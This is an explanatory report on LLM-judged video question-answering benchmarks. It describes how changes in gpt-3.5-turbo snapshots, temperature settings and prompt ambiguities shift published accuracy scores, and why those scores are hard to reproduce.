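# Judge version drift and run-to-run variance in GPT-scored video benchmarks

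## How does a GPT model score an answer about a video?

In video question answering, a computer system writes answers to questions about video clips. Since 2023, many published results on this task have come from a test that uses two language models. The video model being tested receives frames from the video and a question, and writes an answer. A judge model, usually OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, then compares that answer with the dataset's reference answer and marks it right or wrong. The headline result is the percentage of answers that the judge marks right.

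Researchers began using a GPT model as a judge because video models had started to write whole sentences, while the answers in the common test sets were only one or two words long. Scores from 2023 and 2024 are out of date as a measure of what video models can do, but the published comparisons between models of that period still depend on them.

### The test sets

Most of these results come from four datasets. MSVD-QA and MSRVTT-QA contain short web clips, with questions that software generated from written captions. *Hierarchical Object-oriented Spatio-Temporal Reasoning for Video Question Answering* (2021) lists the same five question types for both: what, who, how, when and where. Jang, Song and colleagues (2017) built TGIF-QA from animated GIFs. It has several tasks, and GPT-scored papers use FrameQA. A single frame is enough to answer a FrameQA question, and the answer is an object,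 a number, a colour or a location. ActivityNet-QA has much longer videos. Yu, Xu and colleagues (*ActivityNet-QA*, 2019) had annotators write ten questions per video in Chinese, limited the answers to five words, and machine-translated the result into English.

| Test set | Videos | Questions | Questions in the test split | Average clip | Average reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSVD-QA | 1,970 | 50,505 | about 13,000 | 10 s | 1.0 words |
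| MSRVTT-QA | 10,000 | 243,680 | about 73,000 | 15 s | 1.0 words |
| TGIF-QA (FrameQA) | 39,479 | 53,083 | 13,691 | 3 s | one word |
| ActivityNet-QA | 5,800 | 58,000 | 8,000 | 180 s | 1.9 words |

The answer lengths for MSVD-QA, MSRVTT-QA and ActivityNet-QA come from *Supplementary Materials for FunQA* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues). *Direct Preference Optimization of Video Large Multimodal Models from Language Model Reward* (Zhang, Gui and colleagues, 2024) notes that some of the automatically generated questions are ungrammatical or even nonsensical. The judge therefore sometimes has to mark an answer to a question that has no clear meaning.

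### Why exact matching stopped working

Short answers suited the systems of the time. Yu and colleagues treated the task as classification: they took the 1,000 most frequent answers in the training data, and the model picked one. Accuracy was then a count of identical strings,

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[a_i = y_i],$$

where $N$ is the number of test questions, $a_i$ the model's answer, $y_i$ the reference answer, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the two are identical and 0 otherwise. The list covered 85.6% of the test answers, so no model choosing from it could score higher than that. (Their best baseline reached 31.8%.) Two years later *MERLOT* (2021) still handled FrameQA in this way, with a model that selects its answer from a dictionary of words.

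Exact string matching fails when a model answers in its own words. If the reference answer is "guitar" and the model writes "The man is playing a guitar on stage", the strings differ and the answer scores zero. Searching the answer for the reference word would fix this case, but it would still mark "bicycle" wrong when the reference is "bike", and it would mark "There is no guitar in the video" correct. Scoring such answers requires some grasp of meaning, which researchers wanted a language model to provide.

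### The Video-ChatGPT protocol

The standard procedure comes from *Video-ChatGPT* (Maaz, Rasheed and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a video model of that name and a way to test it. In the first stage, the video model answers every test question, and a script saves the answers to a file. In the second, another script sends those answers to GPT-3.5, along with the questions and reference answers. *Quantitative Evaluation Framework for Video-based Conversational Models*, a walkthrough from the university MBZUAI, gives the commands for both stages.

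*MovieChat* (2024), a paper on long videos that follows the protocol, prints the request in full. A system message tells the judge to compare the predicted answer with the correct answer and determine whether they "match meaningfully". Three short instructions follow, and the most consequential is "Consider synonyms or paraphrases as valid matches." A second message supplies the question, the reference answer and the video model's answer as text. The judge must reply with a Python dictionary and no explanation. The `pred` entry holds "yes" or "no", and the `score` entry holds a whole number from 0 to 5, where 5 is the highest meaningful match.

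The request to the judge contains no video frames, so the judge cannot check an answer against the video. It can only decide whether the answer agrees with the reference answer, given the question. If the reference answer is wrong, the judge will normally mark a correct answer wrong.

A script then reads each dictionary and averages the entries. Writing $v_i$ for the verdict on answer $i$ and $s_i$ for its rating,

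$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[v_i = \text{yes}], \qquad \text{Mean score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i.$$

The scores are still called "accuracy", as under the older formula, but they now measure how often a particular judge approves the answers. The first results table already mixed the two measures. Maaz and colleagues reported 64.9% for Video-ChatGPT on MSVD-QA, 49.3% on MSRVTT-QA, 51.4% on TGIF-QA and 35.2% on ActivityNet-QA, with mean scores between 2.8 and 3.3. The same columns listed FrozenBiLM, an earlier model, at 32.2%, 16.8%, 41.0% and 24.7%, with no mean score. Zhang and colleagues repeat the first three FrozenBiLM figures and trace them to the model's 2022 paper, which predates the GPT judge. Some of the apparent jump from 32.2% to 64.9% may therefore come from the change in scoring method, but the table doesn't show how much.

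The prompt specifies an integer rating, but its sample reply gives a rating of 4.8. Maaz and colleagues describe the scale as 1 to 5, while the prompt printed in *MovieChat* uses 0 to 5. The prompt defines only the top of the scale, so a judge has no guidance on what separates a 2 from a 3.

Nothing forces the rating to agree with the verdict. *MovieChat* found replies that paired "yes" with a score of 0 and "no" with a score of 5. Rewriting the prompt did not fix the problem, so *MovieChat* screened the output by hand and kept only the replies in which verdict and rating agreed. This filtering makes each remaining score more believable, but it also removes items from the average, so filtered and unfiltered accuracies are calculated over different sets of questions.

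The protocol's low cost probably helped it spread. *MovieChat* gives a figure of about 250 tokens (the word fragments by which providers bill) per question, so marking all 8,000 ActivityNet-QA answers takes about 2 million tokens. That costs about three dollars at the $1.50 per million tokens that Zhang and colleagues cite for ChatGPT. The organisers of a 2024 long-video competition, *Track 1*, still wanted to avoid the expense, so they gave the same prompt to Google's Gemini-Pro instead.

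### One item, marked by hand

Jang and colleagues illustrate FrameQA with a GIF and the question "What is dancing in the cup?" The reference answer is "Tree". Suppose four video models reply as below, and two judges mark the replies. Both judges follow the prompt but interpret it differently. The replies and marks are invented.

| Reply | Exact match | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|
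| Tree | 1 | yes, 5 | yes, 5 |
| A small tree is dancing in a cup. | 0 | yes, 4 | yes, 5 |
| A potted plant is swaying in a cup. | 0 | no, 2 | yes, 4 |
| A small tree is dancing in a cup while a cat watches. | 0 | no, 2 | yes, 5 |

Both judges accept the second reply, which is the kind the protocol was designed for. The verdict on the third depends on whether "potted plant" counts as a paraphrase of "tree". The phrase is accurate, since a tree in a cup is a plant, but it is less specific than "tree", and the prompt doesn't specify how close a paraphrase must be.

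The fourth reply contains the reference word but also mentions a cat. The judge cannot check whether the cat is in the GIF or the video model made it up. It can ignore the cat because the question was about the thing in the cup, or reject the answer for adding something the reference does not support. The prompt has no rule about extra detail, and when the reference answer is one word, almost any detail in a reply is extra.

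On these four replies, exact matching gives an accuracy of 25%, the strict judge gives 50% with a mean score of 3.25, and the lenient judge gives 100% with a mean score of 4.75. The spread is smaller on real test sets, which contain many easy cases where any two judges would agree. But if the lenient judge accepted a tenth of the ActivityNet-QA answers that the strict judge rejected, their accuracies would differ by 10 percentage points on the same answers.

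### The companion test of five aspects

Maaz and colleagues also released a second test, for longer answers, which many later papers report beside the first. It uses 500 videos from ActivityNet with detailed human descriptions, and GPT-3.5 rates each answer from 1 to 5 on one aspect at a time. There is no yes/no verdict and so no accuracy. The aspects are:

- correctness of information: whether the answer fits the video's content without misinterpreting it;
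- detail orientation: whether it covers the major points, and with specifics;
- contextual understanding: whether it fits the overall context of the video;
- temporal understanding: whether it gets the order of events right;
- consistency: whether the model gives compatible answers to similar questions or about different parts of the video.

*FreeVA* (Wu, 2024) uses the usual abbreviations for the five aspects: CI, DO, CU, TU and CO. According to MBZUAI, the first three share one set of questions, while temporal understanding (TU) and consistency (CO) each have their own. *LongVLM* (2024) lists 2,000 questions for each of the first three, 500 for TU and 1,000 for CO. The CI, DO and CU scores therefore come from the same questions under different marking instructions, so treating them as independent evidence about a model would be a mistake.

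Differences between models on this test are often small. In the 2023 paper by Maaz and colleagues, Video-ChatGPT scored 2.52 for detail and Video Chat scored 2.50. Published scores for the same model can differ by more than that. Maaz and colleagues give Video-ChatGPT 2.40 for correctness and 2.37 for consistency, while *LongVLM* lists it at 2.50 and 2.20.

### The judge's name and settings

Researchers reach the judge through an API, a paid interface to a model on the provider's computers, and select the model by name. An alias is an undated name, such as gpt-3.5-turbo, that the provider can point to a new model at any time. A snapshot is a dated, fixed release, such as gpt-3.5-turbo-0613. *MovieChat* prints a request that uses the alias, so the same code can reach a different judge in a different month. In 2024, Wu described this as an overlooked problem because papers kept comparing their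 scores with older ones even though the default version of GPT-3.5 had been changing.

Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely next word, and raising the temperature makes it pick less likely words more often. When Zhang and colleagues had their own video model always pick the most likely word, it scored 57.8% on one of their tests, compared with 43.3% at a temperature of 1.0. Temperature matters for the judge too, because a borderline answer might get "yes" on one run and "no" on the next. The request in *MovieChat* sets no temperature, so the provider's default applies.

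### Preference training and hallucination

Some of the largest gains on these test sets came from a change in how researchers train video models. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the fine-tuned model and trains on pairs of answers to the same question, one preferred and one rejected. The form that Zhang and colleagues use depends on how far training has raised the log-probability of an answer $a$ to a question $q$ about a video $V$:

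$$r(a) = \log p_{\text{new}}(a \mid q, V) - \log p_{\text{SFT}}(a \mid q, V).$$

Training then minimises the average, over all pairs of answers, of

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(a^{+}) - r(a^{-})\,]\big).$$

Here $a^{+}$ is the preferred answer and $a^{-}$ is the rejected one. An answer's probability is $p_{\text{new}}$ under the model in training and $p_{\text{SFT}}$ under a frozen copy of the SFT model. The logistic function is $\sigma$, and $\beta$ is a constant, which Zhang and colleagues set to 0.1. The loss falls as training makes the preferred answer more likely, and the rejected answer less likely, relative to the frozen copy.

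Preference training is largely meant to reduce hallucination, or statements about things that are not in the video. Zhang and colleagues had their SFT model write six answers to each of 20,000 questions. ChatGPT then scored every answer from 1 to 5 for factual agreement, using a detailed caption of the video as evidence. Answers scoring 3 or more could serve as preferred and lower ones as rejected, which gave about 17,000 pairs. A model that makes fewer false statements should give more correct answers, so papers on preference training cite accuracy on the standard test sets as evidence that the training works. With gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 as judge, average accuracy over MSVD-QA, MSRVTT-QA and TGIF-QA rose from 62.65% for the SFT model to 70.75% after DPO.

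Higher accuracy is weak evidence of less hallucination. As the cat in the cup illustrates, a model may lose no marks for an invented detail if its answer also contains the expected word. It can therefore score higher by including that word more often while inventing as much as before. Zhang and colleagues concede that single-word reference answers hinder the evaluation of hallucination.

To address this, they built a new test on the same videos, with longer reference answers and a caption for the judge to consult. The caption gives the judge at least some chance of detecting when an answer describes something that isn't in the video. On the MSVD-QA videos, the DPO model scored 73.64% on this test and the SFT model scored 66.99%. However, the judge was gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, the same snapshot that had scored the answers for the training pairs, so part of the gain could come from the DPO model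 having learned to produce answers that this judge scores highly.

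## Which model stood behind the name gpt-3.5-turbo, and when did it change?

Between March 2023 and October 2026, the name gpt-3.5-turbo pointed to three different models in turn. OpenAI released four snapshots in the series, but one never became the default. The shutdown dates below come from *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of models it has withdrawn or plans to withdraw.

| Snapshot | Released | Default behind gpt-3.5-turbo | Shut down |
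|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 | March 2023 | March 2023 to 27 June 2023 | 13 September 2024 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 | 13 June 2023 | 27 June 2023 to 16 February 2024 | 13 September 2024 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | 6 November 2023 | never | 28 September 2026 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 | about 1 February 2024 | 16 February 2024 to 23 October 2026 | 23 October 2026 |

The alias went out of service on the same day as 0125, the last snapshot it pointed to.

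### How the default moved

OpenAI announced the first switch on 13 June 2023 in *Function calling and other API updates*. Applications using the alias would move automatically from 0301 to 0613 on 27 June. Developers could still request 0301 by its dated name. OpenAI planned to withdraw 0301 that September, but after customer feedback it postponed the withdrawal to June 2024 at the earliest.

In the same post, OpenAI said it offered dated names because a new version might do worse on some tasks even if it improved on most of the company's metrics. Developers could pin a version, and OpenAI promised not to make changes to a pinned model that would affect its outputs. In a February 2024 thread about 0125 on OpenAI's developer forum, a user complained that 0613 had repeatedly changed its behaviour under its own dated name. The user gave no measurements, so this is weak evidence against the promise.

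OpenAI planned a second switch, to 1106, for 11 December 2023, but cancelled it and edited the announcement to say that the upgrade "will no longer be happening". It gave no reason. According to a reply in the forum thread *Did gpt-3.5-turbo ever point to gpt-3.5-turbo-1106?*, OpenAI cancelled the switch because users found significant problems in the new model. A team that called the alias in the winter of 2023–24 therefore got 0613, even though 1106 was the newest snapshot.

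The alias moved to 0125 in February 2024. OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) announced 0125 on 25 January and said the alias would follow two weeks after the launch. The company's documentation later gave the date as 16 February, but on 17 February it still described 0613 as the current default, as another forum user complained that day. A researcher who checked the documentation then could have reported the wrong judge version in a paper.

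The judging request relies on a system message and a fixed reply format, and OpenAI advertised changes in how the model handles both. It described 0613 as easier to steer through the system message and 0125 as more accurate at responding in requested formats. Neither announcement mentions marking answers, and a developer reading them would have had no reason to expect that the first switch could change an accuracy score by about ten percentage points.

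### The same code, a different judge

Most papers used the alias because, as Wu points out, they reused the evaluation code that Maaz and colleagues had released with Video-ChatGPT. That code calls gpt-3.5-turbo with no date.

Suppose a team ran the code on the same file of saved answers in May 2023, November 2023 and March 2024. The judge would have been 0301 the first time, 0613 the second and 0125 the third. The answers, prompt and script would be identical, so the team would have no reason to suspect a change. A long job could also have switched judges partway through. For example, an MSRVTT-QA run that started on 15 February 2024 and finished two days later might have averaged the verdicts of two models.

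Researchers seldom rescore old answers, though. They usually score their own new model and copy the other models' results from earlier papers. A results table compiled this way in spring 2024 could easily contain scores from all three defaults in one column.

Developers who noticed the February switch could return to an earlier snapshot by requesting it by name. When a summarising task stopped working overnight, the user who opened the thread about 0125 fixed it by requesting 0613. A reply in *Will gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 be unusable soon after 0125 launch?* confirmed that the dated name would keep working until at least June. It worked until September, although OpenAI closed 0613 to new users on 17 June 2024. All four snapshots were therefore in service at once for about seven months, and two papers from the same month could have used different judges under the name GPT-3.5.

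The gpt-3.5-turbo alias did not change again after 16 February 2024, so any evaluation that called it directly from OpenAI after that date used 0125 as the judge. OpenAI also pushed users toward 0125 when it withdrew the two oldest snapshots, because it recommended the alias as the replacement for both.

### Azure's separate calendar

Microsoft also sells access to the same models through its Azure cloud service, where the judge is called gpt-35-turbo. Azure customers deploy a particular version and can let Microsoft update it automatically.

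Azure kept older versions of gpt-3.5-turbo available longer than OpenAI did. In the autumn of 2024, Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service model deprecations and retirements* still listed 0301 as the default version, more than a year after OpenAI had moved its alias away from it. Microsoft planned to retire 0301 and 0613 on 27 January 2025, four months after OpenAI had shut both down. It had already postponed the date several times, moving the retirement of 0613 from August 2024 to October, then November, then January.

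For customers who had chosen automatic updates, Microsoft planned to start moving deployments of 0301, 0613 and 1106 to 0125 on 13 November 2024. That was the schedule as of that autumn, and it may have slipped again, given the earlier postponements. A team that scored its answers through Azure in October 2024 may therefore have used 0301 or 0613 while a team calling OpenAI's alias was using 0125. If the Azure team scored a second model in December with the same settings, it may have used a different judge version from the one it used in October.

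### Guessing the judge from a paper's date

Because so few papers named their snapshot, later authors had to infer it. Wu did this in a table comparing earlier video models with FreeVA, a method that applies an image model to video frames without training on video. The table labels each earlier result with the March, June or January version of GPT-3.5, and an asterisk marks labels guessed from the earlier paper's timing. Only one of the eleven earlier models has a label without an asterisk.

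Some of those guesses are set out below, beside the default in the month when each paper first appeared.

| Video model | First appeared | Wu's label | OpenAI's default at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenBiLM | 2022 | 0301 (guess) | none; the series did not exist |
| Video-ChatGPT | June 2023 | 0301 (guess) | 0301 until 27 June |
| MovieChat | July 2023 | 0125 (guess) | 0613 |
| BT-Adapter | September 2023 | 0613 (guess) | 0613 |
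| LLaMA-VID, Video-LLaVA, Chat-UniVi | November 2023 | 0613 (guess) | 0613 |
| VaQuitA | December 2023 | 0301 (named in the paper) | 0613 |

The MovieChat label looks wrong. The paper first appeared about six months before 0125 existed, so its original scores cannot have come from that snapshot. Wu may have relied on the date of the revised version, which came out at a conference in 2024, or MovieChat may have rescored its answers before that version appeared. The request printed in the paper uses only the alias, so it doesn't show which snapshot produced the scores.

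The label matters because Wu reports FreeVA's results under three judges so that readers can compare each older model with the FreeVA score from the same snapshot. On MSVD-QA, MovieChat scores 75.2%, while the smaller FreeVA model scores 73.8% under 0125 and 71.2% under 0613. MovieChat therefore leads by 1.4 points if the guess of 0125 is right, and by 4.0 points if the judge was 0613.

VaQuitA is a more serious problem for the method. It is the only entry in the table that names its judge, so it is the only one where we can check the snapshot inferred from the date. The date points to 0613, but VaQuitA used 0301, which had stopped being the default five months earlier. One case can't show how often this happened, but other teams could also have pinned an old snapshot without mentioning it.

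The FrozenBiLM row has a different kind of error. Its MSVD-QA and MSRVTT-QA figures predate the GPT judge, so no version of GPT-3.5 scored those answers.

Inferring the judge from a paper's date works only if the authors called OpenAI's alias, ran the scoring shortly before posting the paper, and did not revise the numbers later. For most papers from this period, outsiders can't confirm any of that. A guess is still better than assuming every score came from the same judge, and the asterisks mark where the uncertainty is.

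### What one team did after 0613 disappeared

By 2025, OpenAI no longer offered the judge version that researchers needed to compare new models with results from late 2023. *SlowFast-LLaVA-1.5* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), an Apple paper on a family of small video models, therefore reported using 0125 for ActivityNet-QA and the five-aspect test. It warned that its scores "cannot be directly compared" with work that used 0613 or an unknown version, and its results table marks the affected baseline scores with a double dagger.

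This rules out some natural comparisons. Among models of about three billion parameters, SlowFast-LLaVA-1.5 scores 55.5% on ActivityNet-QA, and LinVT-Blip3 scores 58.9%, marked with a double dagger. The 3.4-point gap may reflect a better model or a more lenient judge. Xu and colleagues leave the question open, which is reasonable without LinVT-Blip3's saved answers to score again.

Their marking is incomplete, however. Video-ChatGPT's 35.2% appears in the same column without a dagger, although Maaz and colleagues published it in 2023, before 0125 existed. The team may have missed it because the score had been copied from table to table for two years.

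### The October 2026 shutdown and the next judges

On 22 April 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut down 0125 and other old models on 23 October. *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, reproduces the email that customers received.

The shutdown went ahead. In *Fim de uma era*, published on 27 October by the Brazilian technology site BIT magazine, Batista (2026) reported that OpenAI had switched off old versions of GPT-4 and o1 on 23 October. Both belonged to the same batch as 0125. By November, OpenAI had also removed gpt-3.5-turbo from its list of upcoming shutdowns.

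This time OpenAI did not point the alias to a newer model. It recommended gpt-5.6-terra as a substitute, but developers have to make the switch themselves, so the evaluation code from 2023 no longer runs as released. This is less misleading than the earlier switches, because a failed request is much harder to overlook than a change of judge. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date, but that is little help to an outside group that wants to check a published score.

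Moving to a newer OpenAI judge only postpones the problem. OpenAI shut down the preview versions of GPT-4 Turbo on 26 March 2026, and scheduled the stable GPT-4 Turbo and the first GPT-4o snapshot to shut down on the same October date as gpt-3.5-turbo-0125. It plans to shut down the remaining GPT-4o snapshots on 14 January 2027, along with GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. OpenAI announced this on 14 October 2026, three months ahead, although its stated minimum notice for generally available models is six months.

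Newer models aren't lasting much longer. The first GPT-5 snapshot, dated 7 August 2025, is due to shut down on 11 December 2026, after sixteen months, compared with fifteen for the 0613 snapshot. A research team that picks a judge at the start of a project could lose it before other groups can compare their models with the published results, unless the team uses an open-weight judge and keeps a copy.

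## How far do scores move when only the judge's version changes?

Replacing one gpt-3.5-turbo snapshot with another can change a video model's measured accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Two papers from 2024 measured this effect. Wu scored FreeVA with all four snapshots, and Zhang and colleagues scored seven video models with three of them. These video models are long out of date, and OpenAI has withdrawn all four snapshots, so outside groups can no longer repeat the measurements. The tables in these two papers are probably most of what anyone will learn about how the snapshots compare.

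### FreeVA under four snapshots

Wu ran FreeVA on LLaVA-1.5, an open model trained on images, in versions with about 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Wu's released code keeps the two stages of the Video-ChatGPT protocol but lets users choose the GPT-3.5 version, so the figures in each column below presumably come from a single file of answers. All figures are for the 13-billion-parameter model, and a dash means Wu gives no figure.

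| Snapshot | MSVD-QA accuracy | MSVD-QA mean score | MSRVTT-QA accuracy | ActivityNet-QA accuracy | ActivityNet-QA mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0301 | 82.4% | 3.99 | 73.6% | 59.1% | 3.59 |
| 0613 | 71.8% | 3.80 | 59.2% | 54.5% | 3.46 |
| 1106 | 74.4% | 3.95 | – | 54.4% | 3.52 |
| 0125 | 74.4% | 4.06 | 61.1% | 51.6% | 3.54 |

The 0301 snapshot accepted far more answers than any later one. Switching from 0301 to 0613 lowered accuracy by 10.6 points on MSVD-QA, 14.4 on MSRVTT-QA and 4.6 on ActivityNet-QA. MSRVTT-QA has about 73,000 test questions, so roughly 10,500 more of its answers were marked wrong. For comparison, replacing the smaller LLaVA-1.5 with the larger one raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.1 points, depending on the test set and the snapshot.

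Wu reports one figure per snapshot and no repeated runs, but random variation is unlikely to explain changes this large. Even if every verdict were a coin toss, accuracy over MSVD-QA's roughly 13,000 questions would have a standard deviation of only about 0.4 points. The difference between 54.5% and 54.4% on ActivityNet-QA, however, is too small to be meaningful.

Switching the judge from 0613 to 0125 raised accuracy by 2.6 points on MSVD-QA and 1.9 on MSRVTT-QA, but lowered it by 2.9 on ActivityNet-QA. The smaller model shows the same pattern, with changes of +2.6, +1.5 and −2.5. A team might have scored its new model in March 2024 and copied its baselines from papers that had used 0613. If the new model responded to the switch as FreeVA did, it would have looked about 2.6 points too good on MSVD-QA and 2.9 points too bad on ActivityNet-QA relative to those baselines.

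This rules out the simplest correction, adding a fixed number of points to every old score. A separate correction for each test set would fit FreeVA's results better, but it would be based on only two sizes of one model.

### Accuracy and mean score can move apart

Papers usually report mean score alongside accuracy, but the two often move differently when the judge's snapshot changes. Between the 1106 and 0125 snapshots, FreeVA's accuracy on MSVD-QA stayed at 74.4% while its mean score rose from 3.95 to 4.06. On ActivityNet-QA, its accuracy fell by 2.8 points while its mean score rose slightly.

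The contrast is sharper between the first snapshot, 0301, and the last, 0125. On MSVD-QA, 0125's acceptance rate was 8 percentage points lower than 0301's, but its average rating was higher, so the two measures disagree about which judge was more lenient. Readers also can't use a stable mean score as evidence that the judge stayed the same, or convert a change in one measure into a change in the other.

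An unchanged accuracy can hide changed verdicts, too. Let $a$ be the share of all answers that the old judge accepted and the new one rejects, and $b$ the share that the old judge rejected and the new one accepts. Then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = 100\,(b-a), \qquad \text{changed verdicts} = 100\,(a+b)\%.$$

If accuracy stays at 74.4%, then $a$ and $b$ are equal up to rounding, but they need not be zero. The two judges could agree on every answer or disagree on a tenth of them, with 5% changing in each direction. The totals in Wu's table fit both cases. For the same reason, the 14.4-point drop on MSRVTT-QA means that at least 14.4% of the verdicts changed between 0301 and 0613, and possibly many more.

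### Seven models under three snapshots

FreeVA alone can't show whether these shifts come from the judges or from some peculiarity of its answers. In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues tested seven models: Video-ChatGPT, Chat-UniVi, Video-LLaVA, two sizes of LLaMA-VID, and the SFT and DPO versions of their own model, LLaVA-Hound. For the five existing models, they generated new answers from the public code and weights instead of copying published results. They then used the prompts from Maaz and colleagues to score all seven on MSVD-QA, MSRVTT-QA and TGIF-QA with 0301, 0613 and 1106, but not 0125.

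Averaging their accuracies over the seven models gives these levels:

| Test set | 0301 | 0613 | 1106 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSVD-QA | 83.0% | 73.4% | 77.1% |
| MSRVTT-QA | 73.3% | 59.8% | 63.7% |
| TGIF-QA | 61.7% | 51.0% | 54.2% |

The drop from 0301 to 0613 is 9.6 points on MSVD-QA and 13.6 on MSRVTT-QA, close to the 10.6 and 14.4 points that Wu found for FreeVA. Two teams using different video models got nearly the same result, so either team's set-up is unlikely to explain the drop. MSRVTT-QA was the most affected test set in both experiments.

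When the judge changed from version 0301 to 0613, the averages of all seven models over the three test sets fell by 10.4 to 12.2 points. The change from 0613 to 1106 then raised the averages by 2.1 to 6.9 points, a spread wide enough to matter when comparing models. Video-LLaVA, for example, averaged 71.02% under 0301, 59.70% under 0613 and 62.89% under 1106.

Mean scores again changed differently from accuracies. On MSVD-QA, average accuracy was 5.9 points lower under 1106 than under 0301, but no model's mean score differed by more than 0.10 between the two. Video-ChatGPT's mean score was 4.00 under 0301 and 4.01 under 1106, while its accuracy fell from 78.62% to 73.02%.

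Zhang and colleagues used this experiment to pick the judge for their main results, choosing 0613 because its scores came closest to those in the Video-LLaVA paper. Wu lists Video-LLaVA's published accuracies as 70.7% on MSVD-QA and 59.2% on MSRVTT-QA. Zhang and colleagues got 71.75% and 58.97% with 0613, compared with 81.44% and 73.29% with 0301. Matching scores is a better way to identify an unnamed judge than using the paper's date, though here both point to 0613. However, someone has to run the old model again, and the method assumes that the new answers are about as good as the original ones.

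The paper also makes an error in the judge's version, the detail it asks other authors to report. Its main text gives the judge as "gpt-3.5-turbo-0611", a snapshot that OpenAI never released, and a few lines later as gpt-3.5-turbo-0613. The version that Zhang and colleagues published in 2025 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, keeps the error and repeats it in the caption of a new results table. The "0611" is almost certainly a misprint for 0613, but readers can work that out only because the other mention is correct.

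More recent judges disagree as well. In *Understanding AI Evaluation Patterns* (2025), GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 scored the same machine-written image descriptions, using one set of questions written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to keep the criteria equal. GPT-5's whole score distribution was lower than those of the other two. These are different models judging images, so the result doesn't show how many points a video score would move, but it is a reason to expect scores to shift when a team replaces 0125 with a current OpenAI model.

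### The five-aspect ratings hardly changed

Wu also ran the five-aspect test for longer answers. FreeVA's ratings, again for the larger model, were almost identical under three snapshots.

| Snapshot | Correctness | Detail | Context | Temporal understanding | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0301 | 2.88 | 2.52 | 3.25 | 2.32 | 3.07 |
| 0613 | 2.90 | 2.52 | 3.26 | 2.32 | 3.07 |
| 0125 | 2.88 | 2.52 | 3.25 | 2.34 | 3.05 |

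No aspect moved by more than 0.02. Wu notes this stability but doesn't explain it, so any explanation is conjecture. Graded ratings may be part of the reason, since a slightly stricter judge can take off a point where a yes/no judge would reject the whole answer. They can't be the full explanation, because the mean score on MSVD-QA also averages graded ratings, and it varied by 0.26 across the snapshots. Perhaps the longer reference answers matter more. A full sentence covers more of the reply than one word does, so the rating depends less on how the judge treats details the reference omits.

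A scripting error that sent all three runs to the same snapshot would also produce rows this similar. Nothing in the released code suggests that this happened, since the five-aspect script takes the GPT-3.5 version as a setting too. But the result comes from one video model, and it would be more convincing if it held for a second.

If it holds, some published comparisons are safer than their authors thought. Xu and colleagues cite Wu when they warn about mixed snapshots on both ActivityNet-QA and the five-aspect test. Wu's figures support the warning for ActivityNet-QA. For the five aspects, they suggest that a gap of 0.3 between two models probably doesn't come from the judge's version. But a gap of 0.02, like the one between Video-ChatGPT and Video Chat on detail, is no larger than the shifts in the table.

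### A published score that no snapshot reproduces

When two papers report different scores for the same model, the judge's version can't always account for the whole difference. Video-ChatGPT is one example. Maaz and colleagues reported 64.9% on MSVD-QA and identified the judge only as GPT-3.5. Three others have since rerun the model and got higher scores.

Choi, an undergraduate at Kyung Hee University, wanted a fair baseline and posted the results as issue 135 in the Video-ChatGPT project on GitHub. Choi consistently got higher accuracy than the paper reported and asked whether something was wrong with the set-up. Choi specified the model weights but identified the judge only as "GPT-3.5-Turbo".

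| Who scored Video-ChatGPT | Judge | MSVD-QA | MSRVTT-QA | TGIF-QA | ActivityNet-QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maaz and colleagues | GPT-3.5, snapshot not named | 64.9% | 49.3% | 51.4% | 35.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0301 | 78.62% | 71.67% | 56.31% | – |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0613 | 68.55% | 58.90% | 47.83% | – |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1106 | 73.02% | 62.09% | 47.76% | – |
| Wu, 100 frames | 0613 | 67.1% | – | – | – |
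| Wu, 4 frames | 0613 | 67.8% | – | – | – |
| Choi | GPT-3.5-Turbo, snapshot not named | 68.74% | 57.19% | – | 40.68% |

The published MSVD-QA figure is lower than every later one. Scores from 0301 match the published results worst, with gaps of 13.7 points on MSVD-QA and 22.4 on MSRVTT-QA. Yet 0301 is the natural guess for the original judge, because it was the default for most of June 2023, the month the paper came out.

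The 0613 snapshot comes closer, leaving a gap on MSVD-QA of 3.7 points by Zhang and colleagues' figures, or as little as 2.2 by Wu's. A gap of that size isn't unusual. The four other existing models that Zhang and colleagues reran score between 1.1 and 5.0 points higher on MSVD-QA under 0613 than their published figures in Wu's table, and the three papers that introduced them date from when 0613 was the default. On MSRVTT-QA, though, the same four models land within about 1.5 points of their published scores, while Video-ChatGPT scores 9.6 points above its published figure. On TGIF-QA, Video-ChatGPT's published score is 3.6 points above the new one. If the original judge was 0613, something else must have lowered the published MSRVTT-QA score and raised the TGIF-QA one.

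The choice between the old and new figures can change which model ranks higher. BT-Adapter, a model from September 2023, has a published accuracy of 67.5% on MSVD-QA. It beats Video-ChatGPT in Wu's results table, which repeats Video-ChatGPT's original score of 64.9%, but loses to it in the main table by Zhang and colleagues, which uses their own figure of 68.6%.

Several other differences could explain the gap, and the evidence against some is stronger than against others. A different test split is an unlikely cause, because Choi got almost the same results on the validation and test splits: 68.1% and 68.74% on MSVD-QA, and 57.1% and 57.19% on MSRVTT-QA. A user could still easily run the wrong questions, since the guide from MBZUAI shows commands only for ActivityNet-QA and mentions unspecified "dataset-specific changes" for the rest.

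The judge's prompt is a somewhat weak explanation too, because Zhang and colleagues used the original paper's prompt. It could still matter if Maaz and colleagues changed the prompt between scoring their model and releasing the code. The instructions given to the video model might also have differed.

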